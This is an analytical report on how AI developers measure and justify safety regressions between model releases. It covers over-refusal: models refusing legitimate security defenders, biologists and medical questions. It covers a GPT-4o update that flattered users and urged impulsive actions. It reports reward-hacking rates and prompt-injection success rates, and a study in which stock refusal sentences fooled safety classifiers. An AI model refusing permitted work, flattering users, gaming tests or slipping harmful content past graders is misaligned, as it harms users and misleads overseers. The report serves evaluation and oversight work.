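equivalent number of independent prompts = total answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 100 requests in five wordings each and ρ = 0.5, the 500 answers are worth about 167 independent prompts.

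### Drift between releases

A developer that compares each model only with the one before it can lose safety gradually, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol's score on sexual content involving minors. Scores on other sexual content also fell at each step, from 0.989 for the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.970 for the June version and 0.914 for Sol. OpenAI tested only the last step, a loss of 5.6 points, but the total loss since May was 7.5 points.

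The May card shows a similar decline in sexual content scores, from 0.940 for GPT-5.2 Instant to 0.857 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.806 for GPT-5.5 Instant. In both cases, readers can see the decline because OpenAI printed scores for several model generations in one table.

A non-inferiority margin doesn't prevent drift if each release is compared only with the one before it. Suppose the margin is 1 point and each of six releases raises the violation rate by 0.8 points. With large enough tests, every release can pass, yet the rate rises by 4.8 points in total.

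The remedy is for the developer to keep one older model available as a fixed reference, run it on every new test, and require each release to stay within the margin of both the reference and the previous release. The developer should choose the reference before seeing the scores, since it could otherwise report whichever comparison it preferred. For example, Sol scored 7.5 points lower on sexual content than the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant, but 2.6 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant, which scored 0.888. The developer also shouldn't automatically pick the model with the highest past score, since the best of several noisy scores is often partly luck.

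Changes to the tests make a fixed reference harder to use, since scores from different cards aren't comparable. GPT-5.5 Instant's score on hate rose from 0.827 in the May card to 1.000 in the August card, while its score on gore fell from 0.703 to 0.604. Most of these changes probably come from the test, since the August card lists later updates of the model separately. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, readers can't convert them from one card to the next with a single adjustment. OpenAI had also merged its hate and harassment categories by May, so scores for either category can't be compared with those from before the merger. The blogger thezvi also found many measurements in the earlier GPT-5.6 card incompatible with those in past cards.

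Rescoring the reference model on the new test solves part of this problem. But if the policy has also changed, the reference model loses points for following rules that were correct when OpenAI trained it, or gains points if the new rules are looser. In the release where the test changes, the developer can separate these effects by running both models on the old and new tests and grading them under both policies. This takes more work, and if every model scores near 1 on the old test, that test can reveal only a large drop. But without results from both tests, nobody can tell whether a year of small changes added up to a loss.

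### Prompts chosen from the old model's failures

A developer's choice of prompts can make a worse model look better. Suppose an old model breaks policy on 500 of 10,000 requests and a new one on 1,000, and their failures are independent. Both models will then fail on only about 50 of the same requests. If the developer builds a test from the 500 requests the old model failed, the new model will fail only about 10% of that test, even though it breaks policy twice as often overall.

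If the developer builds its test from the old model's 500 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%. The developer sees a huge improvement in a model that fails twice as often. On a test made from the requests that either model failed, the new model is correctly shown to be worse, although neither score resembles its true rate:

| Test set | Prompts | Old model's safe completion rate | New model's safe completion rate |
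|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Requests the old model failed | 500 | 0% | 90% |
| Requests either model failed | 1,450 | 65.5% | 31.0% |

Real tests are usually less distorted than this. Models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, so the new model might also fail 60% of the prompts the old model failed, and score 40%. It still couldn't score lower than the old model on this set, because the old model's score is 0%. The old model may also pass some prompts on a second attempt, because its answers vary between runs. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks around cases that its "existing models" handled badly, which spreads the disadvantage over several models.

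Removing easy prompts, as OpenAI did in December 2025, has a similar effect. It makes a test better at showing differences between existing models, but a future model could fail prompts that all of them handle safely. In the example, 950 of the new model's 1,000 failures are on requests that the old model handled correctly, so a developer that had removed those requests would miss all 950 failures.

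A random sample of real requests avoids the problem because it isn't selected using past failures. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes estimating violation rates on user conversations with identifying details removed, as it had done for GPT-5.4 Thinking. As with online experiments, the samples have to be large to show a change in rare violations. A developer can use the difficult prompts to find weaknesses and the random sample to estimate how often they matter.

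### Errors by the grader

A grader can flag answers that break no rule, as Google said had happened with many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's apparent violations. In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, the score on hate fell from 0.943 to 0.868. OpenAI traced the fall to requests to translate text containing forbidden content, and its policy allows such translations. It kept the uncorrected score in the table and explained it in a note, so readers can't tell whether any of the fall was real.

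Developers have more reason to investigate scores that fall than scores that rise. If they look for false positives only after a bad result, they will correct mistakes that make a new model look worse and leave those that make it look better.

A grader can also pass a harmful answer because it contains refusal wording. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, which looks at safety guards, classifiers that label text as harmful or harmless. The training data for one guard, WildGuard, included 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. About half were refusals, all labeled "unharmful". A classifier can learn from such data that refusal wording means an answer is safe, even when harmful content follows.

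To test this, Feng and colleagues inserted stock refusal sentences into otherwise unchanged harmful answers. In one test of 282 harmful answers, at least one of three refusal sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless in 37.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% for sentences that weren't refusals. WildGuard had caught only 67% of the harmful answers before the change. Smaller versions of the same classifier were generally easier to fool than larger ones. Two classifiers trained on a wider variety of safe answers had error rates of about 5% with the refusal sentences, little higher than with the non-refusal sentences.

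Feng and colleagues also partly fixed the mistake by identifying and suppressing a small number of internal components responsible for it, without retraining the classifiers. Across seven classifiers, this cut the average rate of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4% and left ordinary accuracy about the same.

The finding matters for models that mix warnings with partial help, because their answers contain more refusal language. Suppose the old model breaks policy on 8% of prompts, in blunt answers, and the grader catches 95% of the violations. The reported rate is 7.6%. The new model breaks policy on 10% of prompts but surrounds the harmful content with disclaimers, and the grader catches only 70%. The reported rate falls to 7.0%, even though the new model breaks policy more often. Google and OpenAI use their own graders, and the study doesn't show that those have this weakness.

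Simple graders also make mistakes when measuring over-refusal. Anonto and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "sorry" or "can't". An answer that apologises and then gives everything the user asked for would count as a refusal under that rule.

### Correcting a rate by hand

Developers can estimate the size of these errors by having people check a sample of the grader's decisions. The sample has to include answers the grader passed as well as answers it flagged. The corrected rate is:

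corrected rate = (flagged answers × share confirmed + unflagged answers × share found to break policy) ÷ all answers

Suppose the grader marks 2,000 answers from each model. It flags 200 of the new model's answers, and reviewers who read 100 of these confirm 70%. They also read 300 of the 1,800 unflagged answers and find that six, or 2%, break policy. The estimated number of violations is 140 + 36 = 176, or 8.8%. The old model's figures can be corrected in the same way:

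| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged, out of 2,000 | 120 | 200 |
| Flagged answers that reviewers confirm | 90% | 70% |
| Unflagged answers that reviewers find to break policy | 1% | 2% |
| Violation rate according to the grader | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Rate after checking flagged answers only | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Rate after checking both groups | 6.3% | 8.8% |

The grader alone shows a 4-point regression. Checking only the answers it flagged reduces the regression to 1.6 points, while checking both flagged and unflagged answers gives 2.5 points. Reviewing only flagged answers, as Google described doing for Gemini 2.5 Flash, can lower a violation rate but cannot raise it.

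The correction adds its own uncertainty because reviewers check only a sample of answers. This leaves a margin of roughly 1.7 points either way on the new model's 8.8%, before counting the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Most of that margin comes from the unflagged answers, because the estimate of 36 missed violations is based on only six that reviewers found. A developer with limited time would therefore do better to spend it reading more unflagged answers rather than more flagged ones. Reviewers also shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, since they might judge the new model more leniently if their company is about to release it.

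### An outside comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o

Critics' tests need the same scrutiny. In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, published *The Illusion of AI Safety*. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that CCDH gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts each, about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. CCDH judged 63 of GPT-5's answers (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%) harmful.

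The difference is 9.2 points, with z about 1.4 if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The 95% interval runs from about 3 points in GPT-5's favour to 22 points against it. The result makes a regression more likely but doesn't establish one. It also doesn't show that GPT-5 is no worse, because GPT-5 would fail a non-inferiority test with any reasonable margin. An unpaired test would need about 460 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

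A paired test could give a stronger result. If both models received the same prompts and GPT-5 also gave harmful answers to at least 45 of the 52 prompts that GPT-4o failed, the difference would be statistically significant. The number of prompts that both models failed can't be calculated from the two totals.

Press accounts treated the finding as more certain than it is. Landymore, in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, called GPT-5 "demonstrably a step backwards" on safety. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarised CCDH's finding as "significantly more harmful responses", but the difference is not statistically significant unless the overlap was large. CCDH's Kaun (2026) still presented the 53% and 43% figures without a margin of error in slides from May.

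CCDH also found that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Chance can't explain a gap that large. But an invitation to continue isn't a policy violation in itself, and how much harm it does depends on whether the model offers, for example, to help find a counsellor or to give further dangerous detail. The figure is good evidence of a change in conversational style and weaker evidence of a change in safety.

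OpenAI replied that CCDH had tested GPT-5 through the API, the interface for software developers, and not through ChatGPT, which has more safeguards. It added that the results didn't reflect its October improvements. These included an updated GPT-5 model that was better at recognising distress, automatic routing of some conversations to safer models, and parental controls.

The first point limits what CCDH can say about ChatGPT users, including the claim in MLex's summary that GPT-5 does worse "when integrated into ChatGPT", but it doesn't invalidate a comparison between two models tested the same way. OpenAI's own published scores also come from models without system-level safeguards, so the company can't reasonably reject CCDH's comparison for that reason alone.

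OpenAI's second point has some support. In an addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI compared the August version of ChatGPT's default model with the October update and reported that responses falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations had dropped by 65% to 80%. The August version scored only 0.251 on mental health, which also suggests that it had serious weaknesses in subjects close to those CCDH tested. But OpenAI created new test sets for this comparison, and if it drew them from the August version's failures, that selection would exaggerate the improvement.

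CCDH's earlier work suggests that its percentages depend heavily on the prompts. For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, published earlier in 2025, CCDH wrote 60 prompts for three fictional 13-year-olds and ran each one 20 times through the API. The study reports that 53% of the 1,200 responses were harmful. CCDH had held the original conversations with GPT-4o. If the API runs used the same model, GPT-4o's rate was 53% on those prompts and 43% on the later ones, a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 1,200 responses are also less evidence than they seem, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. If the correlation between those answers is ρ = 0.5, the responses provide about as much evidence as single answers to 114 independent prompts.

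Researchers can settle the dispute over the API by testing both the model and the product. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) did this for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in English and French, and treated the gap between the two results as the safety that the consumer product adds. In 145 of 420 multi-turn attacks, the system produced the harmful content in full. That 35% average combines systems that nearly always refused with much weaker ones, so the results for each system are more useful.

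## The reasons given for accepting a regression

Google and OpenAI have given several reasons for releasing a model when they had found a regression or couldn't rule one out, often more than one for the same model. Each reason depends on facts that the developer could publish.

### The extra violations are not serious

Google conceded that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke policy more often than the old model but argued that the additional answers did little harm. It has repeated this argument in shorter form for later Flash models.

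The mildness of the additional violations is a good reason to accept a regression only if nearly all of them are mild and the few that aren't don't outweigh the rest. If 1,000 additional violations consist of 999 suggestive stories and one usable recipe for a poison, a developer can truthfully call them overwhelmingly mild, but the recipe may matter more than all the stories.

A developer could support the claim that the new model's violations are not severe by having reviewers grade violations from the old and new models, without knowing which model wrote each one, and publishing the counts. If reviewers read n violations from the new model and find no severe ones, the true share of severe violations could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. For 300 violations, that is 1%. A model that produced 10,000 violations a day could then be producing up to 100 severe ones a day.

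Severity also depends on who reads the answer. A sexual scene written for an adult novelist is more serious if a child receives it. Google was preparing to open Gemini to children under 13 when the preview's figures came out.

Google relied on tests of a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, to judge whether 2.5 Flash could give the most dangerous kinds of help. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview reached none of the critical capability levels in Google's safety framework, so Google reasoned that 2.5 Flash was unlikely to reach them either. This is a sensible reason to expect that 2.5 Flash could give only limited help with, say, a cyberattack. It doesn't apply to hate speech or encouraging suicide, because a model needs no unusual capability for these if it doesn't refuse.

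### Filters catch the extra violations

OpenAI pointed to a filter when GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on sexual content, and Google lists safety filtering in its products among the safeguards for 2.5 Flash. A filter can make up for a regression if it covers every route to the model and catches the kinds of unsafe answer that the new model gives more often. A developer could show this by running the same prompts through the bare model and the finished product, for both the old and new versions, and publishing all four rates of unsafe answers.

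An existing filter reduces the harm from a regression but does not eliminate it. Sol's violation rate on sexual content rose from 3.0% to 8.6%. If a filter catches 90% of violations from either model, violations get past it on 0.30% of the test prompts with the old model and 0.86% with Sol, almost three times as many. To bring the rate back to 0.30%, the filter would have to catch 96.5% of Sol's violations.

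The filter also protects only the people who use the product it belongs to. OpenAI, answering CCDH's criticism of GPT-5, said that the API had fewer safeguards than ChatGPT. A company that builds a companion app on the API may therefore get the looser model without the filter that justified its release. The argument fails for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without a filter. Meta can't point to filters for every copy of Llama, as Google can for its Gemini products. According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter, co-founder and chief scientist of the AI safety company Gray Swan, told reporters that organisations hosting open-weight models themselves want reasonable alignment built in.

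A single filter can become the excuse for relaxing several protections. Imagine that account checks stop half of all harmful requests, the model refuses 99% of the rest, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful answers that remain. One team then trains the model to refuse only 95%, and another drops the account checks, each pointing to the filter. Out of a million harmful requests, the number that succeed would be:

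| | Filter works | Attackers get past the filter |
|---|---|---|
| All protections in place | 500 | 5,000 |
| Model loosened and account checks dropped | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The table assumes that the layers fail independently. But a request disguised well enough to fool the model may also fool a filter that is itself a language model, so the true numbers could be worse.

Filters can also block legitimate users, which undoes the looser model's intended benefit. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 on medical questions. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set modelled on US medical licensing exams, and 99.4% of 1,122 rare-disease cases. The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any written test. Fable 5 was right on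 96.6% of the MedQA questions it answered.

Most of these refusals seem to come from a filter. On one test of specialist exam questions, 266 of 305 refusals contained no text, and in the other 39 the model had already produced substantial clinical reasoning when the block took effect. According to Anthropic's documentation, such queries pass to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers them. Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of this in any of the 1,945 refusals they logged through the API. They couldn't inspect Anthropic's system, but a doctor using the API would have received no answer either way.

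### Live experiments show no increase in harm

OpenAI used this argument for Sol's regression on self-harm. It deserves weight because live experiments reflect ordinary use, but the experiment has to be large enough to reveal the harm, run long enough for the harm to develop, and use a grader that can detect it.

For the rarest harms, even a million conversations per model is too few to reliably detect an increase. If the old model gives a dangerous reply in one conversation per million and the new model in two, an experiment would need about 23 million conversations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a product that handles 500 million conversations a week, the new model would give 500 more dangerous replies every week.

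Looking only at conversations in which the user shows signs of distress reduces the amount of review, but not the number of conversations the developer needs. If one conversation in 1,000 is of this kind, the developer still needs 23 million conversations per model to find 23,000 of them. People can read a good part of 23,000 conversations carefully, but they could not read 23 million.

A short experiment can also miss harms that appear slowly, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, which can build up over months. Sol did worse on self-harm in simulated long conversations, and a brief experiment made up mostly of short chats would include few long ones. The experiment counts bad replies but doesn't measure what happens to the people who receive them.

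A developer that wanted to rely on this argument would publish the number of conversations, the number involving distressed users and the largest increase the results could not rule out. OpenAI promised to keep monitoring Sol after launch, which would cover many more conversations, but only once people were already using the model.

### Separate tests show no change

Google said that 2.5 Flash did about as well as 2.0 Flash on its assurance evaluations. Google hides the prompts for these evaluations from the developers to prevent them from tuning a model to the tests.

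Overfitting makes scores look too good, so it doesn't explain why 2.5 Flash's score got worse on the tests its developers could see. The hidden tests therefore don't automatically take precedence over the visible ones, and the two results have to be reconciled.

The gap could exist because most of the hidden prompts are clear cases. If both models always handle 90% of them safely, a regression of 8.7 points on the other 10% comes to only 0.87 points over the whole test.

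The argument would become strong if Google showed that the hidden prompts included the suggestive and hateful fiction where it had found most of the real violations, and that the test was large enough to detect a rise of the reported size. A hidden test with a non-inferiority margin fixed in advance would be better evidence than any explanation a developer wrote after seeing a bad score.

### Other safety measures improved

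Developers often justify a worse result on one measure by pointing to gains on others. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra partly because it respected restrictions better than its predecessor, although it was harder to monitor. Google reported that 2.5 Flash had higher violation rates but a better tone.

A gain on one measure can partly make up for a loss on another if both protect against the same harm, as Astra's respect for restrictions and its monitorability do. A better tone makes up for much less, because a less preachy refusal is more pleasant for the user but doesn't prevent any violations.

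When the measures concern different harms, comparing models requires knowing how many conversations of each kind there are. A new model might give bad replies 2 percentage points less often in conversations about self-harm and 9 points more often in response to hateful requests. With 50,000 self-harm conversations and 5,000 hateful requests a day, it would give 1,000 fewer bad replies of the first kind and 450 more of the second. With the traffic reversed, it would give 100 fewer and 4,500 more. The test scores are the same in both cases. Even when the traffic is known, adding up the bad replies counts a bad reply to a suicidal person the same as an insulting joke.

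A developer that runs many safety tests will nearly always have an improvement to report. If a new model is exactly as safe as the old one and each of eleven scores moves up or down by chance, at least one score will rise more than 99.9% of the time. A gain on one measure is therefore a better reason to accept a regression on another if the developer named the compensating measure before testing.

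### What refusing costs

Google said that 2.5 Flash engaged with prompts that earlier models had wrongly refused, and Anthropic advertised a fall in unnecessary refusals with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The claim that earlier models refused too often has more independent evidence than any other argument, though the evidence is stronger for some subjects than others.

Security provides some of the clearest cases. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a legitimate defender, but the models refused 12.2% of them, including 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware.

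The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the requests to remove these statements, refusals fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the models treated claims of permission as a sign of a trick. Attackers often make such claims, so there is a basis for treating them this way, but in this competition it affected only defenders.

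The study probably overstates the problem today. The three models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals. The study also doesn't show that a refusal led to a successful attack.

In biology, newer models can be stricter than older ones. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set keeps the same task but changes the target from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. In May 2026 they gave each request to 19 models five times. The models refused between 0% and 91.5% of the harmless versions.

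Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the harmless versions, and Opus 4.7, a later model, refused 76.6%. Both refused every request in the most dangerous group, so the test couldn't measure any gain there from the additional caution, though Opus 4.7 may resist subtler attacks better. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused only 3.0% of the harmless versions, 81.7% of the most dangerous group and all of a separate set of requests that any model should refuse. A model can therefore be much more useful to biologists without answering plainly harmful requests.

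The evidence from medicine is mixed. *IatroBench* (2026) measured the harm caused when models leave out clinical guidance. When asked about withdrawal from benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, some models told patients to see a doctor or go to an emergency department but gave no schedule for reducing the dose. Existing safety tests would record no harm from that answer. According to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), the benchmark has 60 scenarios and 3,600 answers from six models. The five models compared gave more complete guidance to a user who asked as a physician than to one who asked as a layperson with the same problem. The patient also could not tell from the answer that the model had held anything back.

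Outright refusals of medical questions are rare in most models. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages, and the models refused between 0% and 0.44% of them. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test of 610 conversations about mental health, only two of 20 models refused any. Claude Opus 5 declined ten, including some in which a clinician asked about patient care, and Claude Fable 5 declined three.

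These findings are compatible with those from *IatroBench*. *HealMed* counted a refusal only when the model declined and gave no substantive information, so an answer that sent a patient to a doctor with a few general remarks would not count. Much of the harm from caution may come from thin answers, which an over-refusal rate misses. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental health professionals experience refusals, also warns that a badly handled refusal can deepen a person's distress or put them off seeking care.

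Developers sometimes also cite refusals to answer factual questions. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused as much as 70% of the time on tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 answered far more often. On questions about real people it gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more facts. On a second set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

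That result shows how much a cautious model can withhold, but it is weak evidence about over-refusal, meaning the refusal of requests that look harmful, because most of the refusals amounted to "I don't know". In one exception, Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds to name the building where a well-known YouTuber had married. OpenAI had also switched off web browsing, and with browsing the models answer nearly all such questions correctly.

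The harm from refusals can justify a regression only if it occurs in the same subject as the extra violations. A model's refusal to help biologists is a good reason to loosen its handling of biology, but not to accept more hateful or sexual content, where Google found most of 2.5 Flash's real violations. To justify that increase, Google would have needed to show how often the older model refused legitimate fiction writers.

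### An exchange rate with assumed numbers

Once a developer knows the harms on both sides, it can compare them directly. The numbers in this example are assumptions, except for the 4.1-point rise, which comes from a real test and matches the text result for the 2.5 Flash preview. Applying that rise to live traffic is also an assumption.

Of every million requests, let 1,000 be harmful and 20,000 be borderline but legitimate. The new model answers the harmful ones 4.1 points more often, and it refuses the borderline ones 10 points less often:

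extra harmful answers = 1,000 × 0.041 = 41

additional people helped = 20,000 × 0.10 = 2,000

The release helps about 49 people for each additional harmful answer (2,000 ÷ 41). It is worth it if one harmful answer does less damage than 49 wrongful refusals.

Whether the trade is worthwhile can depend on how severe the violations are. If each of the 41 answers is as bad as 10 wrongful refusals, the total harm equals 410 refusals, well below 2,000. If 40 of them are that mild and the last one is as bad as 5,000 refusals, the total is 5,400 and the trade is bad. The average severity of the violations is less informative than the severity of the worst few.

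It also matters who bears the harm. An adult who asks for a gory story gets what they asked for and is the main person exposed to it, whereas a fraudster's victims gain nothing from the looser model and had no say in its release. If each of the 41 answers were a fraud script that its user sent to 100 people, the scripts would reach 4,100 people, about twice as many as the looser model helped.

The share of harmful requests affects the rate most directly, and outsiders usually don't know it:

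| Harmful requests per million | Extra harmful answers | People helped per extra harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 488 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 49 |
| 10,000 | 410 | 4.9 |
| 50,000 | 2,050 | about 1 |

The same model could be a good release in an office assistant and a bad one on a service that attracts abusers.

Some wrongly refused users would have reworded the question and got an answer anyway. If half of them would have, the looser model helps only 1,000 more people, and the rate falls to 24 to 1. But some people with harmful aims would have found the same material elsewhere, so answering them adds less harm.

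A single rate for all requests also hides differences between types of request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging each type of security request separately, based on how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much damage the attack could do, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users make such requests, and how technically complex the task is. A developer using this framework could make the model less strict where defenders ask often and the risk is low, and keep it strict elsewhere. This would achieve most of the 2,000 gains with fewer than 41 additional harmful answers.

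### What outside tests can confirm

Developers make nearly all the measurements behind these arguments themselves, so independent tests are valuable. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. These include tests for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

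iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, gives some of the first results. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of reward-hacking tests across 25 scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. On prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

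The low cheating rate for GPT-6.2 Astra fits OpenAI's view that its newer models are better behaved. The high rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash reveals a weakness that doesn't appear in Google's table of content violations. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it is also developing 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

The reported results can't confirm or refute a particular regression because they compare current models from different developers rather than two versions from the same developer. To check whether GPT-6.2 Astra became easier to jailbreak, Gray Swan would have to run GPT-6 Astra on the same attacks. The results also don't cover gore, sexual content or replies to people in distress, where OpenAI found that Sol scored worse. Tests run through the API may also miss the developer's filters, as with CCDH's tests of GPT-5.

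Other public rankings share some of these limits. The security research non-profit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard in July and reported wide differences between developers' safeguards (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). A ranking by resistance to attack doesn't show whether a robust model also refuses harmless requests.

*Fortress*, a benchmark from Scale AI, where Campbell and colleagues work, is better suited to judging a trade between safety and helpfulness. It pairs each of more than 1,010 adversarial prompts with a harmless one and gives every model a risk score and an over-refusal score. If a new version had a higher risk score than the old one but the same over-refusal score, the claim that users gained from fewer refusals would look doubtful, at least on weapons, political violence and crime, the subjects the test covers.

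Outside testers can make that comparison only while both versions are available. OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT the same day it published Sol's regressions.

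## Who decides which regressions are tolerable

At Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, a few senior people decide whether to release a model with a known regression, usually before any outsider can compare it with the previous model. Staff give them test results, and an internal committee may advise them. The written rules for these decisions mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as help with building a biological weapon. The companies rely largely on judgement when a model gives more hateful or sexual answers, or worse replies about self-harm.

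### Who gathers, advises and decides

At Google DeepMind, the team that builds a Gemini model tests it during and after training, and specialists attack it by hand and with automated tools. Assurance evaluators from outside the team then run prompts hidden from the builders and give them only high-level findings. The Responsibility and Safety Council comments on early ethics and safety assessments during development and later decides whether to release the model.

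In the card for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google names the assurance results as the evidence the council reviewed. The 8.7-point rise in text violations came from separate tests run during development, so it may have had little influence on the council's decision. Google doesn't say in the card who sits on the council, what result would make it refuse a release, or whether anyone can overrule it.

OpenAI describes its process in more detail in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm. For a model near one of the framework's danger thresholds, staff report on what the model can do and how well the planned safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The CEO, or someone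 the CEO designates, then decides and can accept whatever risk remains.

OpenAI's advisory group can't block a release. The CEO or the CEO's designee appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without its participation. The board can reverse a decision if it learns of a problem in time, and its Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder for management to quietly ignore the group's advice.

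Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the versions in force from October 2024 to February 2026, the CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together, so the officer had more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. Before releasing a model, the two had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic then rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Like OpenAI's, the policy mainly covers catastrophic risks.

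### Rules for catastrophes and judgement for the rest

In its framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The harm must also be one that people couldn't have caused with the tools available in 2021. A chatbot writing more hateful stories or answering suicidal users badly doesn't meet these criteria. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many risks that are less severe, but the framework doesn't set the rules for them.

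OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and now handles it through usage policies and investigations of misuse. The company said persuasion risks didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm.

Even for the three tracked categories, a fall in refusals wouldn't show up in the capability tests, because OpenAI runs these on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. The fall would matter at the next stage, when OpenAI judges whether refusals, monitoring and access limits together reduce the risk enough. The same 5-point loss can therefore trigger a formal review under the framework if it concerns cyberattacks on a highly capable model, but not if it concerns gore.

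OpenAI treats the tracked categories more cautiously than harms such as gore and sexual content. When it found that GPT-6 Astra might be able to carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It was willing to refuse too much at first and loosen later, warning that the new safeguards would create more friction for legitimate users than it ultimately intended. By contrast, it released GPT-5.6 Sol even though the model did worse on gore and sexual content, and promised to keep monitoring.

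Neither OpenAI nor Google gives a figure in these documents for how much a violation rate may rise. OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" and to blocking evaluations, which a model must pass before launch, but doesn't publish the pass marks. Google calls its regressions "non egregious" without defining the term, and doesn't publish its launch thresholds for child safety.

It would be easy to set a numerical limit but harder to set a good one. Suppose a developer promised not to accept a measured rise of more than 2 points in any violation rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have failed on text and images, and Gemini 3.8 Flash on its multilingual tests. GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed on five tests: sexual content, gore, extremism, emotional reliance and self-harm in long conversations. The extremism failure might be noise, because that test seems very small.

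The o1 model would also have failed on its image tests, even though it wrongly refused far fewer legitimate requests than GPT-4o. This is a fair argument for judgement and for different limits for different categories, but a weaker one for having no limit, because a developer could publish a limit and explain each exception. Readers would then know when, and by how much, a company had departed from its own standard.

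### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI had no sycophancy scores for comparing the new model with the old one, so the people who approved the release had no measured regression to consider.

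OpenAI gives its account of the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users and later said this was "the wrong call".

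The A/B test ratings were weaker evidence than they seemed because OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update. A model trained to win approval can be expected to get high ratings, so they don't show that its answers are good for users. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were independent of those ratings.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Delaying the launch for a few more days of testing would have done little harm by comparison.

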